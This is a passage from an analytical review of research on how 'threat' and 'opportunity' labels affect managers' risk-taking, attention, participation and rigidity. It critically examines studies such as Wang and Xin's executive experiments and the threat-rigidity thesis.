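Wang and Xin then gave memos about a joint venture or a lawsuit to 172 first-year business students in Hong Kong and 127 Chinese senior executives. Each memo had an opportunity version and a threat version, and each person read one memo. They recruited the executives, who came from a variety of industries, through executive MBA courses. The table gives the share who chose the risky option, which was competing in the joint-venture memo and going to court in the lawsuit memo.

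| | Opportunity wording | Threat wording |
|---|---|---|
| Students, joint venture | 35.7% (15 of 42) | 73.8% (31 of 42) |
| Students, lawsuit | 40.5% (17 of 42) | 89.1% (41 of 46) |
| Executives, joint venture | 32.4% (11 of 34) | 17.2% (5 of 29) |
| Executives, lawsuit | 33.3% (11 of 33) | 41.9% (13 of 31) |

The students took far more risk under the threat wording, the reverse of the results in Beijing and in Highhouse and Yüce's experiments. Wang and Xin report the Beijing and Hong Kong results in the same paper but don't comment on the difference. They write only that the students were susceptible to framing, which would be true whichever wording led to more risk.

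The gaps of 38 and 49 points are unlikely to be due to chance. The p-values are 0.0005 and below 0.0001, and the gaps appear in separate groups of students who read about different problems.

National culture doesn't explain the reversal well either, because both groups of students were Chinese. Beijing and Hong Kong may differ, but in Wang and Xin's figures for the disease problem, country mainly affected whether a framing effect appeared. With 600 lives at stake, American participants showed an effect and Chinese participants didn't, though Chinese participants showed a clear one with 6,000. The effect didn't reverse by more than a few points in any of the American, Chinese or Belgian samples.

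The Hong Kong students may have read the threat wording as describing losses and the opportunity wording as describing gains. Prospect theory would then predict the pattern they showed, with more gambling under threat, for both memos. But the Beijing students read a joint-venture memo with similar wording and did not respond this way. This explanation therefore works only if the Hong Kong and Beijing memos differed in some way, and Wang and Xin do not print the versions they used in Hong Kong. A small difference could be enough, such as a threat version that described all the outcomes, and not only the odds, as losses.

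The size of the number students read could also explain the lawsuit result, but not the joint venture result. If the lawsuit memo offered either a two-in-three chance of winning or a one-in-three chance of losing, the second might have sounded reassuring, because one in three is a small chance of something bad. In the joint venture memo, the Beijing threat version gave a two-in-three chance of the bad outcome, which sounds worse than the alternative. If the Hong Kong version did the same, students who reacted to the number should have competed less, but they competed twice as often.

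The Hong Kong students probably read the gain version of the joint-venture memo, because Wang and Xin write that the sure option and the gamble had the same expected value, which is true only of that version. If so, the closest comparison is with the Beijing students who read about gains. The threat groups in the two cities chose the gamble at similar rates, 69.7 and 73.8 per cent. The cities differed mainly in their opportunity groups, at 69.4 per cent in Beijing and 35.7 per cent in Hong Kong. A general taste for gambling under threat would not produce this pattern. Something about the opportunity version seems to have made the Hong Kong students cautious.

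Mood is another possible explanation. Mittal and Ross (1998), in *The Impact of Positive and Negative Affect and Issue Framing*, studied how mood and framing affect the way people interpret an issue and how much risk they take. But if experimenters assign people to wordings at random, a gloomy class will be about equally gloomy in both groups. Mood could then make the class more or less responsive to wording, but it could not by itself create a 38-point gap between groups within that class.

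The simplest explanation would be that someone accidentally swapped the opportunity and threat columns for the students. Swapping them back would leave every statistical test unchanged and make the figures agree with Highhouse and Yüce on both problems. Nothing in the paper shows that this happened, and an inconvenient result isn't evidence of a mistake. But the result is large and reverses an earlier one without comment, so it would be worth checking the original data before building on it. Until someone repeats the experiment and publishes the full wording, the safest reading is that wording can have a large effect on students' choices, in a direction we can't predict from the words "opportunity" and "threat".

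### Are executives immune?

Neither of the executives' differences was statistically significant, so Wang and Xin conclude that the executives were "immune" to framing. They attribute this to experience in organisations, which they believe teaches managers to focus on the company's real situation rather than the wording.

The samples were too small to support that conclusion. Subtracting the threat figure from the opportunity figure gives these results for the executives:

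| Memo | Difference in risky choices | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Joint venture | +15 points | about −6 to +36 points |
| Lawsuit | −9 points | about −32 to +15 points |

Both intervals include zero, so the executives may not have responded to the wording at all. But the intervals also include effects large enough to matter to a company. The joint-venture interval includes the 29-point effect that Xie and Wang found with the loss memo in Beijing, so the executives could have been as responsive as those students. If the true difference was the 15 points in the table, an experiment of this size would have detected it only about three times in ten. Detecting it eight times in ten would take about 125 executives for each wording, four times as many as Wang and Xin had.

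Across both memos, 32.8 per cent of executives took the risk under opportunity wording and 30.0 per cent under threat wording. This small gap does not show that executives were immune to the wording, because the two memos produced differences in opposite directions that nearly cancel in the combined figures. If threat wording made executives more careful about a joint venture and more willing to fight a lawsuit, the average would be the same as if they had ignored the wording.

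The results do support a more modest conclusion, that the executives responded differently from the Hong Kong students. On the joint venture, threat wording raised risk-taking by 38 points among students and lowered it by 15 among executives, a difference of 53 points, with an interval from about 25 to 82. On the lawsuit, the wording effect was about 40 points larger among students, with an interval from about 11 to 69. The doubts about the students' results also apply to this comparison. If someone did swap the students' columns, the joint-venture difference between the groups would shrink to 23 points, and chance could explain it.

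Even a reliable difference would not show that organisational experience caused it. Senior executives on an MBA course are older than first-year students, probably richer, and may have studied decision-making in class. They also chose the risky option much less often overall (31.5 per cent, against 60.5 per cent of students), which left less room for a memo mentioning a threat to make them more cautious.

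Wang and Xin also say in their abstract that executives slightly changed their choices depending on whether the situation was a gain or a loss. This appears to refer to the 25.4 per cent who took the risk on the joint venture and the 37.5 per cent who took it on the lawsuit. That difference could easily be due to chance, since its interval runs from about −4 to +28 points. It also compares a joint venture with a lawsuit, which is the confound for which Wang and Xin criticise Highhouse and Yüce.

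Larger and more recent experiments make general immunity to wording look unlikely. Mayiwar (2025), in *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing*, reports four preregistered experiments, for which he committed to his hypotheses and analysis in advance. The 1,337 participants, all in Norway, chose between a safe and a risky option in problems modelled on the disease problem. Mayiwar adapted the problem to the work of three groups. Financial advisers at a trade union considered a pension investment, while leaders in a local government organisation and leaders and other staff at a hospital considered layoffs. The fourth group, a mix of employees and leaders, considered a salary negotiation.

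Participants gave their preference on a scale from 1, strongly preferring the safe option, to 9, strongly preferring the risky one.

| Group | Gain wording | Loss wording |
|---|---|---|
| Financial advisers | 3.16 | 3.48 |
| Local government leaders | 4.30 | 4.70 |
| Hospital leaders and staff | 4.11 | 4.44 |
| Mixed employees and leaders | 3.28 | 3.61 |

All four groups leaned towards the safe option on average, but less strongly when the wording was about losses. The effect was statistically significant each time but small, at roughly 0.15 to 0.18 standard deviations, and would rarely turn a firm preference for the safe option into a choice of the risky one. Mayiwar also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect and no effect, and they were inconclusive in every experiment. The results are more persuasive together than individually because the same pattern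 appeared in four different groups.

The effect may be larger when people see only one version of a problem, as most readers of a memo do. Mayiwar's participants answered both the gain and the loss version, so some may have noticed that the options were the same and tried to answer consistently.

Mayiwar expected people to decide differently for a client or a colleague than for themselves, which is relevant to managers because they usually risk an organisation's money and other people's jobs. He found no consistent difference in risk preference, and deciding for someone else did not reliably weaken the framing effect. Professional responsibility for others therefore seems to offer little protection against framing.

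Mayiwar's experiments are a poor test of threat and opportunity labels, because they changed only whether outcomes appeared as gains or losses. The less attractive wording also increased risk-taking, the opposite of the wording effect that Highhouse and Yüce found. The results are still evidence against the broad idea that experience teaches professionals to ignore wording. If executives resist the label "threat", the reason must be one that doesn't also make them resist descriptions of losses.

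### Threatening events and the decision to innovate

A newer pair of experiments again found that people make fewer bold decisions under threat. For *Market disruption, innovation, and uncertainty*, Zürn, Buder and Unfried (2024) recruited two samples of 150 US adults online and gave them six business scenarios, each in a different industry. Each scenario described a company, a possible innovation, and an event caused by a change in the law, demand or competition. Each participant read three scenarios with a threatening event and three with a favourable one, and decided each time whether the company should innovate.

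In the first experiment, participants chose to innovate in 72 per cent of the opportunities and 65 per cent of the threats. In the second, the figures were 77 and 58 per cent. Both differences were statistically significant. If innovating is the riskier choice, they are in the same direction as Highhouse and Yüce's wording effect.

However, Zürn and colleagues changed the event itself. Suppose the dishwasher company could develop a water-saving machine, and the number of restaurants was either falling or rising. Fewer restaurants would mean fewer buyers, so declining to develop the machine could be sensible. Zürn and colleagues describe reluctance under threat as a systematic bias, but the experiment cannot separate bias from a reasonable response to worse facts. It shows even less about what would happen if the number of restaurants fell in both versions and only the label changed.

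Their explanation begins with two sources of uncertainty. Let E be the effect of the event on the company, I the uncertain benefit of innovating and c its fixed cost. A company that does nothing gets E, while a company that innovates gets E + I − c. If the two uncertainties are independent, innovation contributes this share of the total uncertainty, measured as variance:

Var(I) / (Var(E) + Var(I))

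Zürn and colleagues assume that the effects of threats are harder to predict than those of opportunities, because people feel less in control of threats. For example, if innovation has a variance of 4, it accounts for half of the total variance when an opportunity also has a variance of 4, but a quarter when a threat has a variance of 12. Innovating should therefore seem relatively less risky under threat. Consistent with this, participants judged innovating to be the more uncertain option in 74 per cent of opportunities and 66 per cent of threats.

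Zürn and colleagues use this shift to reconcile their results with prospect theory. They argue that if innovation seems less risky under threat, refusing to innovate may be a way of seeking risk. The argument doesn't follow from their model. In the example, innovating raises the variance from 4 to 8 under the opportunity and from 12 to 16 under the threat, so doing nothing is the less uncertain option in both cases. Participants also considered innovation the more uncertain choice in two-thirds of the threats, so their reluctance to innovate looks more like ordinary caution.

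The second experiment tested a different explanation, that people fear regretting a failed innovation more when the company is under threat. Participants expected more regret in that situation, and those who expected more regret were less likely to innovate. But regret explained very little of the effect. The estimated effect of threat on innovation shrank only from −0.93 to −0.90 when the analysis accounted for regret.

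Zürn and colleagues suggest that the threat effect was larger in the second experiment (19 points, against 7 in the first) because participants had just answered questions about regret. If so, a question asked shortly before a decision can change how strongly people react to bad news. The explanation is plausible, but the two experiments had different participants, and the second group also answered questions about how proud they would be of a success. A proper test would randomly assign people to answer the regret questions or skip them.

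Zürn and colleagues expect professionals to be less willing to innovate overall but to show the same difference between threats and opportunities. Wang and Xin's executives did take fewer risks than students, which fits the first part of that prediction. Their results give little support for the second part, because the executives took fewer risks when the joint venture was described as a threat but more when the lawsuit was, and neither difference was statistically significant.

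## Labelled issues, executive attention and who takes part in the decision

In the experiments on risk, participants received two options and picked one. A director who opens a real memo must first decide how much time the issue deserves, whom to consult and whether to pay for more analysis. Researchers call these choices the decision process, and they often measure its comprehensiveness, or how thoroughly managers gather information and compare alternatives. A label could change the process without changing the final choice. For instance, the dishwasher director might read "threat" and settle the matter with the finance chief before the head of repairs has heard about it.

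### Seventy college presidents

In *Effects of decision motive and organizational performance level on strategic decision processes*, Pashiardis and Baker (1992) gave 70 presidents of Texas community colleges a case study about a college facing several situations, which the researchers labelled as threats or as opportunities. The case also described how well the college was performing. Pashiardis and Baker then looked at how the presidents would make decisions, including whether they would hire outside consultants or rely on their own people, and whether they would commission formal analysis or trust their instincts. The study has the same title and the same two variables as an experiment Fredrickson published in 1985.

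It is unclear whether the presidents believed the labels. Pashiardis (1995) gives two answers when he looks back on the study in *Problem and dilemma identification and formulation as the most critical element*. He first reports that the labelling worked, because when a situation was described as a threat, the presidents perceived it as one. Two pages later he writes that all the presidents regarded the cases as opportunities, whatever the label.

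The two statements can't both be literally true. They would be compatible if the first referred to a difference between averages. For example, on a hypothetical scale from 1 (clearly a threat) to 7 (clearly an opportunity), the presidents' average rating might have been 5 with the threat label and 6 with the opportunity label. The label would then have changed the ratings, but both groups would still have leaned towards opportunity. Gooding's car-industry managers also leaned that way before they had much reason to, so some general optimism among senior leaders is plausible. But this reading of the two passages is a guess. If the second passage is literally right, the label did not change perception at all, and the study cannot test what happens when a leader sees a threat.

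The results for performance are clearer. Presidents who read that the college was doing excellently tended to use more outside consultants and carry out extensive analyses before deciding. Those who read that it was doing poorly relied more on existing staff and tried to reach a consensus, which Pashiardis explains as a way to avoid the consequences of a wrong decision. He says only one thing about the label, that he and Baker agreed with Fredrickson that threats and opportunities lead to very different processes. He doesn't say which process went with which label, so his account neither supports nor contradicts the expectation, drawn from the 1987 model, that fewer people take part under threat.

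Pashiardis argues that a successful organisation has spare resources, so its leader relaxes and searches for less information. His own performance result does not fit this theory, because the presidents who read about the thriving college wanted more analysis. Perhaps spare money makes consultants affordable. *Icarus’ Paradox Revisted* (2008) reports the opposite pattern in a study of 45 top management teams, where better performance went with less comprehensive decisions. In a companion study of 51 chief executives, better performance also went with framing issues as threats. The Texas presidents were responding to a description of somebody else's college, whereas a chief executive who has had several good years has a record of success to protect. Elbanna, Thanos and Jansen (2020), in *A Literature Review of the Strategic Decision-Making Context*, reviewed 87 empirical papers on strategic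 decisions and found results in both directions on this question.

If other managers respond as the presidents did, a line of background in a memo can matter as much as its label. An assistant who opens with "after our best year yet" may make the director more willing to pay for a market study, whether the memo then calls the rival a threat or an opportunity.

### Who takes part in a crisis

Ashmos and colleagues used data from high-ranking executives in 21 defence contracting companies to compare how much top executives took part in resolving crisis issues and opportunity issues. The executives took part significantly less in resolving crises. The size of the gap depended on each company's climate, meaning how it usually processed information and how much it encouraged people to take part in decisions.

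Readers of the 1987 model expected this result, and it comes from working executives. However, the label was "crisis", and a crisis differs from an ordinary threat at least in how little time it leaves. A slow fall in the number of restaurants threatens the dishwasher company, but nobody would call it a crisis. If the company's warehouse floods on a Monday morning, the director may leave out half the management team because they can't be reached before noon. Participation would then fall for a reason unrelated to loss or lack of control.

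Ashmos and colleagues advise executives to make a special effort to resist this narrowing of who takes part. That is good advice if the executives they leave out know something useful and there is time to ask them. In the flooded warehouse, asking them might only delay pumping out the water.

In a 1985 experiment summarised by Elbanna and colleagues, Fredrickson found that decision processes became more comprehensive in response to a crisis. This is compatible with fewer people taking part, since three people can analyse a problem more thoroughly than ten. The context of the decision influenced inexperienced executives but may not have affected experienced ones. Elbanna and colleagues conclude that research on crises and opportunities is too inconsistent to support a general rule.

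It also matters who counts as a participant. *Do public frontline managers involve frontline professionals in managerial decision-making* (2024) reports surveys of physicians in Danish public hospitals before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. The harder the pandemic hit a department, the more its frontline professionals took part in operational decisions about how to solve problems. Those departments faced a real emergency, so the result provides little evidence about labels. It does show that a crisis can widen participation among frontline staff, whereas Ashmos and colleagues looked only at the top of the organisation. The dishwasher director could leave the marketing chief out of the discussion and still consult two repair engineers.

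Ashmos, McDaniel and Duchon (1998) point out that organisations develop routine responses to issues, so their rules or past performance may predispose them to involve certain people in a decision, however managers interpret the issue. If the dishwasher company always sends pricing questions to the same four people, a memo about a cheaper rival will reach those four whether the rival is labelled a threat or an opportunity.

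### Urgency and feasibility

In the competing scheme of urgency and feasibility, an issue is urgent if leaving it alone would do serious harm, and feasible to resolve if managers understand it and have the means to deal with it. An issue that is both urgent and feasible to resolve builds momentum for change. The organisation's beliefs and resources influence both judgements, so a company with idle repair staff will find it more feasible to offer contracts to cafés than one whose engineers are working weekends.

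Managers often ignore developments they see as clearly bad, because they can't think of anything to do about them. They also put off attractive projects for years because nothing bad happens if they wait. This account explains both patterns, which a simple label cannot.

Julian and Ofori‐Dankwa's comparison, in which urgency and feasibility performed better, used firms' reactions to the economic uncertainty of early 2003. The result held both for what firms intended to do and for what they did. The test has an advantage over the case studies because the managers faced a real situation and the consequences of their decisions. The firms were also reacting to the same broad economic event, although it will have hurt some more than others.

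The two schemes overlap. The more managers saw the situation as a threat, the more urgent and less feasible to resolve they judged it, while those who saw it more as an opportunity judged it less urgent and more feasible to resolve. The lower urgency of opportunities conflicts with the 1987 model, in which threats and opportunities are both urgent. The link with feasibility fits the model well, because feasibility resembles the control that managers are supposed to feel over opportunities but not over threats.

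The pattern could also explain why threat and opportunity predict action poorly. Suppose that a firm's readiness to act, A, rises with urgency, U, and feasibility, F:

A = aU + bF

The weights a and b are positive. Seeing a threat raises U by u and lowers F by f, so readiness changes by au − bf. If both weights are 1, and seeing a threat raises urgency by two points and lowers feasibility by two, readiness does not change. A manager who feels strongly that the rival is a threat would then be no more likely to act than one who doesn't, even though urgency and feasibility each have a real effect. With slightly different weights, the threat would increase action in one company and reduce it in another. This equation is an illustration that Julian and Ofori-Dankwa did not estimate, but something like it would produce the inconsistent results that Elbanna and colleagues describe.

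Urgency and feasibility may owe part of their advantage as predictors to their overlap with intentions. A manager who says that an issue needs attention soon and that the company can resolve it has nearly said that the company will act, so such answers should predict intentions well almost by definition. They also predicted what firms actually did, which is more persuasive evidence.

Julian and Ofori‐Dankwa then pooled the questions from both schemes and used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups questions whose answers vary together. They found three underlying judgements: how favourable the issue is, how urgent it is, and how much influence the firm has over it. Together these predicted responses better than threat and opportunity alone, which is unsurprising because they also draw on the questions about urgency and feasibility. Separating the judgements is the more useful result,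 because a single word such as "threat" combines all three and a reader has to guess how much of each the writer meant.

Managers also sort issues in ways that neither scheme covers. In *Important Dimensions of Strategic Issues*, Dutton, Walton and Abrahamson (1989) compared the dimensions in three bodies of literature with those from an empirical study, and found striking differences and some similarities. Gioia and Thomas studied top management teams during periods of change and found that the teams classed issues mainly as strategic or political. A director who sees the memo about the rival as a political issue may first consider which manager wants a bigger budget.

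### Selling an issue to top managers

That suspicion is often reasonable, because the person who writes the memo usually wants something. In *Selling Issues to Top Management* (1993), Dutton and Susan Ashford used the term "issue selling" for what people do to make others notice an issue and understand it in a particular way. They focused on middle managers, who often learn about customers and technology before their superiors do but cannot commit much money themselves. Top managers have time for only a few issues, so an issue can fail because others were raised first or presented better.

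Dutton and Ashford divide the seller's choices into packaging and process. Packaging covers the words that describe the issue, the style of the presentation and the boundaries of the issue. A seller can present the issue briefly or dramatically, connect it to profit, or bundle it with an issue that top managers already care about. On this account, the threat or opportunity label is one of many packaging choices. Process covers whether the seller acts alone or with allies, speaks privately or in a meeting, and uses official channels or informal conversation.

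Sellers also have their own reputations to consider. A seller whose issue turns out to matter becomes known for good judgement, and top managers will probably listen next time. If top managers think the issue trivial or embarrassing, the seller loses credibility and will find the next one harder to sell. The head of repairs at the dishwasher company, for example, may have noticed cafés asking for help with the rival's machine. If she calls the rival a threat and it goes out of business by summer, she looks like an alarmist. Calling it an opportunity may lead somebody to ask her for the repair contracts she seemed to promise. She may choose the label that is safer for her, and the director will take it as a judgement about the rival.

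The decision to speak up is the best-studied part of this account. Dutton, Ashford and colleagues found in 1997 that middle managers look for signs that top managers are willing to listen and that the culture is supportive. In a 1998 study of women managers, Ashford and colleagues linked willingness to raise gender-equity issues to the expected chance of success and the expected damage to the seller's image. These findings support the idea that sellers weigh gains against losses.

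Evidence about packaging is weaker. In 2001, Dutton, Ashford and colleagues analysed 82 accounts of attempts to sell issues, and identified packaging, timing and involving other people as the main kinds of move. The accounts came from the sellers, who may not know why top managers agreed. A seller may credit a careful business case when top managers agreed because the company had had a good quarter. *The Construction of A Strategic Issue*, by Vacquier, Garreau and Dameron, describes thirty years of research that has found a vast range of such actions, but a list of actions doesn't establish how much attention each one wins. To find out whether the label matters, an experimenter would have to send top managers the same issue under different labels and record how long they spent on it.

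Vacquier and colleagues treat issue selling as a narrative process, which suggests another limit on the label's influence. A seller may build a story about the rival over several months of conversations, so that the label on the eventual memo only repeats what the director has already heard. Managers do seem to learn about problems informally. In a study by Lyles and Mitroff (1980), cited by Pashiardis, about 80 per cent said they had become aware of a problem through informal signs. The label should have more influence when the director first learns of the issue from the memo.

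### Does the word attract attention, or does urgency?

The evidence that alarming issues receive more attention comes mainly from comparisons between crises and other issues. Dutton (1986), in *The Processing of Crisis and Non‐Crisis Strategic Issues*, traced several issues of both kinds through one organisation. She proposed that decision-makers devote more resources to crises, centralise authority and produce more explanations of what caused them, and she found preliminary support for these proposals. But crises are urgent, and the other issues were presumably less so. Urgency could therefore explain the extra attention at least as well as threat could. Either could also explain the lower participation that Ashmos and colleagues found in crises.

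Julian and Ofori-Dankwa's results favour urgency as the explanation. The simplest reading is that the word "threat" gets a busy director's attention largely because it suggests that waiting will do harm. In Dutton and Jackson's terms, urgency would be a default value that the reader supplies when the memo gives no deadline. The evidence is indirect, though, because Julian and Ofori-Dankwa measured perceptions, and managers may have decided that the situation was urgent before they called it a threat.

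Urgency is often no more objective than the label. Skade, Lehrer and colleagues (2025), in *The Temporality of Crisis and the Crisis of Temporality*, studied how the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency, constructed urgency to act during a prolonged crisis. In a long emergency, people have to keep deciding which matters cannot wait. A memo writer makes the same kind of decision on a small scale when choosing between "before the spring orders" and "when the board next has time", and either may be defensible.

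A fairly simple experiment could separate the two explanations. Each executive would receive one of four memos about the cheap dishwasher, which would call the rival either a threat or an opportunity and ask for a decision either this week or within a year. If the label works by suggesting urgency, it should make little difference once the memo states a deadline, and executives should pay more attention to an opportunity with a one-week deadline than to a threat with a one-year deadline. If they still spent more time on the threat when the deadlines were the same, the label would affect attention apart from any urgency it suggested.

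## The threat-rigidity thesis and its tests

A director who gives the memo about the rival plenty of time may still use that time badly, by rereading last year's sales figures and calling the same two advisers. In 1981, Staw, Sandelands and Dutton argued that people under threat tend to do exactly this. They described a causal chain:

threat → less information used, and control in fewer hands → reliance on well-learned responses

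A well-learned response is one that people have practised often or that has worked for them before. According to Psych Safety's summary, also titled *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, the paper bases its argument on existing studies and presents no new data.

They claimed that the chain operates in individuals, groups and whole organisations. The claim is ambitious, because a person's attention has little in common with a company's rules on who may approve a purchase. They acknowledged that the studies they combined defined threat and control in overlapping but not equivalent ways, which made their conclusions more speculative than they would have liked.

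### Individuals, groups and organisations

Most of the evidence on individuals came from experiments on stress in the 1940s and 1950s. *Performance in Relation to Anxiety and Stress* lists Cowen's 1952 work among the findings that stress makes problem-solving more rigid. Cowen used puzzles in which people measure out water with jars. In a typical puzzle of this kind, the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 quarts, and the task is to get 100. The solution is to fill the largest jar, then pour off the middle one once and the smallest one twice:

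127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100

After solving several puzzles by the same method, people get jars of 23, 49 and 3 quarts and have to measure out 20. That method still works, since 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20, but 23 − 3 is much quicker. People under stress were more likely to keep using the long method.

Threat also narrows attention, according to *Threat rigidity hypothesis* (2008), a set of reading notes on the 1981 paper. People concentrate on the most prominent signs, miss peripheral ones and may ignore warnings. The dishwasher director might focus on the 20 per cent price gap and skim past the sentence saying the rival has no repair staff.

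For groups, Staw and colleagues drew on research into cohesion and conformity, and they questioned the psychologist Irving Janis's theory of groupthink. Janis had blamed several disastrous policy decisions on members of close-knit groups suppressing their doubts. Psych Safety reports that Staw and colleagues noticed an external threat in every case Janis used, so the threat, rather than the closeness, may have led to the bad decisions. Those cases can't settle the matter, because none of them shows how a close-knit group behaves without a threat. Staw and colleagues also cited better evidence, an experiment in which making groups more cohesive did not worsen their decisions as Janis had predicted.

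They predict that a group's response depends on where members think the threat comes from and whether they expect to overcome it. If members blame an outsider and expect to win, they become more cohesive, support their leader and press one another to agree. People who expect to win have reason to stay and cooperate, and a colleague who raises doubts can seem to be helping the other side. A shared threat may also change whom people see as part of their group. *Deactivating Demographic Faultlines in Teams* (2016) cites research in which a collective threat led people to think of themselves as one group and reduced prejudice between subgroups.

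When a group unites against a threat, it ignores unusual solutions and the people who propose them. At the dishwasher company, the head of repairs may think the rival's machine will bring in years of repair work, but keep quiet because everyone else is planning how to beat it.

Staw and colleagues predicted that if members blame their own organisation or expect to lose, cohesion will instead fall, people will dissent, the leader's position will weaken and control will loosen. A memo writer might therefore affect the response more by suggesting a cause than by using the word "threat". For example, the writer could describe the same price gap as "a rival has undercut us", which blames an outsider, or as "our machine costs too much to make", which blames the company.

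The evidence on organisations came from studies of crises and cutbacks. Communication channels become overloaded, so managers simplify their messages and rely on what they already know. They also move decisions up the hierarchy, make procedures more formal and try to save money.

### When the old response still works

Staw and colleagues argued that rigidity can help or harm depending on how much conditions have changed, although many later accounts treat it as a mistake. A familiar response may be right when change is gradual, because the new threat resembles the ones the response was developed for, but it makes the threat worse when conditions have changed radically. Psych Safety describes the effect as two-edged, because it increases both an organisation's chance of surviving and its chance of failing.

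Suppose a different rival cut its prices five years ago, and the dishwasher company kept its customers by offering them longer repair contracts. If the new rival's machine is cheap and breaks down often, the same offer will probably work again, and the managing director can make that offer within a week, without a market study or a long argument. But if the new machine is cheap because it has few parts that can fail, customers will have little use for a longer repair contract. The company will then have spent money on an offer few customers want and lost several months finding that out.

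The director has to choose before knowing which kind of rival this is, and narrowed attention makes it harder to tell. Plotnick and Turoff (2014) reached a similar view in *Mitigating maladaptive threat rigidity responses to crisis*, a review for emergency managers. They accept that learned responses can be effective, but conclude that rigid ones often fail when a threat is large, new and unforeseen.

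Some researchers define rigidity partly by its outcome. *Resilience mechanisms at work* calls a habitual response "rigidity" if it fails and "sustainability" if it succeeds. This makes the claim that rigidity is harmful true by definition. It also means nobody could say whether the dishwasher company was being rigid until the sales figures came in. It is more useful to define threat rigidity by what people do, and then find out whether it helped.

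### Testing the links one at a time

The first link, from threat to narrower thinking, has some direct support. *Why a threat state during a task conflict may be detrimental* reports three studies of groups whose members disagreed about a decision. Some members were in a threat state, in which people feel that a situation demands more than they can manage, and others were in a challenge state, in which people feel equal to it. Those in a threat state held more rigidly to their initial views and processed information with more bias. The same disagreement could produce either state, so how people interpret a situation seems to matter as well as the situation itself.

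Griffin, Tesluk and Jacobs (1995), in *Bargaining cycles and work-related attitudes*, tested the prediction that threatened groups become more uniform. They surveyed unionised teachers at different points in the cycle of contract negotiations. Teachers whose districts were negotiating that year had more similar attitudes towards pay, benefits and the school administration than teachers surveyed a year before or after bargaining.

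The change was in how much the teachers differed from one another, which is separate from their average satisfaction. In an invented example, four teachers rate their pay 1, 2, 4 and 5 out of 5 in an ordinary year, and 2, 3, 3 and 4 in a negotiation year. The average is 3 both times, but the teachers disagree less in the negotiation year.

An advantage of the design is that contracts usually expire on a fixed date, so it is unlikely that the negotiations took place because teachers had started to agree. However, negotiations also give everyone the same information. Teachers who have just read the union's comparison of local salaries may agree more about their pay without feeling threatened or silencing anybody. A negotiation can also end in a pay rise, so some teachers may have seen it as an opportunity. The results fit the thesis well, but the study measured teachers' attitudes, not the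 quality of any decisions they made.

Stoker, Garretsen and Soudis (2019) ran a much larger test of the claim about control in *Tightening the leash after a threat*, which studied the 2008 financial crisis using ratings of more than 20,000 managers in 980 organisations across 36 countries. On average, five subordinates rated each manager from 1 to 6 on directive leadership, which means giving detailed instructions and expecting people to follow them. Stoker and colleagues compared ratings from 2007 and 2009, adjusting for age, gender, education and similar characteristics because most of the managers were different in the two years.

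Directive leadership rose by 0.043 points, with a 95 per cent interval from about 0.01 to 0.075. That is equivalent to one manager in 23 moving up a full point and the rest staying the same. Stoker and colleagues call their effects relatively small.

The crisis may not have caused all of this rise. Between 2005 and 2014, the average rating went up by 0.014 points a year, so two ordinary years would have added 0.028, which is well inside the interval. Stoker and colleagues argue that the crisis change was significantly larger than normal, but they appear to have compared a change over two years with the usual change over one year. They also had no comparison group, because the crisis affected almost every country in the sample.

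The differences between organisations and between countries give the thesis mixed support. The estimated rise was about 0.106 points in manufacturing and 0.020 in other organisations, where it could easily be due to chance. The rise was also larger in countries where people defer more to authority, which fits the idea of a well-learned response because giving orders is more familiar there. But if threat causes rigidity, a more severe threat should generally cause more of it, and the rise was no larger among managers in financial firms, even though the crisis began in finance, or in countries whose growth fell further.

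Managers' participative leadership, meaning their willingness to delegate and share decisions, also did not fall. Stoker and colleagues had decided beforehand that either no change or a fall would support the thesis. That is a lenient test, because if a few people gain control, everyone else should normally have less. On these figures, managers gave slightly more instructions after the crisis but consulted people about as much as before, which is some reason to doubt that a threat automatically excludes people from a decision.

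*How the Threat of Knowledge Loss Drives Firms' R&D Dynamism* (2025) examines the last link, from threat to familiar behaviour, using a change in American law. Under the inevitable disclosure doctrine, a court can stop someone from taking a job with a competitor if they could hardly do the job without revealing their old employer's secrets. Fourteen states rejected the doctrine at different times, which gave firms there more reason to fear that their staff would leave with valuable knowledge.

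This threat made research and development less dynamic among listed US manufacturers between 1991 and 2015. The effect was larger for firms that faced more competition, and smaller for firms that had spare money or were better at using outside knowledge. Because the threat came from a legal change rather than the firms' own decisions, this is better evidence of cause and effect than a survey of managers would be.

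It is weaker evidence for the mechanism. A firm whose engineers can take a new idea to a competitor will earn less from that idea, so it may sensibly start fewer new projects. Its managers could reach that decision after reading everything available and consulting the whole laboratory. To show rigidity in the 1981 paper's sense, a researcher would also need to find that the managers had centralised control or used less information.

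### Firms that do not fit

The thesis also assumes that threat causes rigidity. In *Managerial autism*, Muurlink, Wilkinson and colleagues studied five Australian firms founded just before the global financial crisis. The crisis affected the Australian economy very unevenly, and these firms were among a minority that grew rapidly between 2005 and 2010. They experienced internal stress, often positive, that was largely independent of the wider economy.

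Muurlink and colleagues suggest that rigidity can help cause a crisis as well as result from one. In their view, managers who handled employees' performance rigidly were likely to create more stress, which, if the thesis is right, would make the managers more rigid still. For example, a manager might respond to a rush of orders by enforcing strict targets. If experienced staff then leave and the rest fall behind, the manager might tighten the targets again.

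Five firms are too few to show how common this is, and all of them were growing fast. The study is useful mainly as a warning that when researchers find rigid management in struggling firms, the rigidity may have come before the struggle or resulted from it. The firms' growth also raises the question of whether only threats lead to rigidity. Most managers would call a surge in new orders an opportunity, but it can overload them as badly as a crisis. If overload makes people rely on familiar responses, some opportunities should produce rigidity too.

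Evidence from the carburettor industry is a more direct problem for the thesis. Carburettors mix air and fuel in an engine, and fuel injection eventually replaced them in cars. In *Threat Rigidity or Threat Action?*, Furr and Snow examined the whole industry over twenty years and found that the threatened firms made an unexpected burst of innovative progress, which they call a "last gasp". They argue that the firms were rational and active, reallocating and recombining what they had. Such a burst can give the firms false hope or defeat the new technology.

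Whether this contradicts the thesis depends on what counts as a familiar response. The firms clearly did not stop innovating, but they worked harder than ever on carburettors, which they knew best, and a defender of the thesis could call that rigid. However, if both less innovation and more innovation count as rigidity, almost no result could count against the thesis. It would be fairer to treat the carburettor makers as an exception to the claim that threatened firms stop innovating, and to leave open whether they innovated in the wrong direction.

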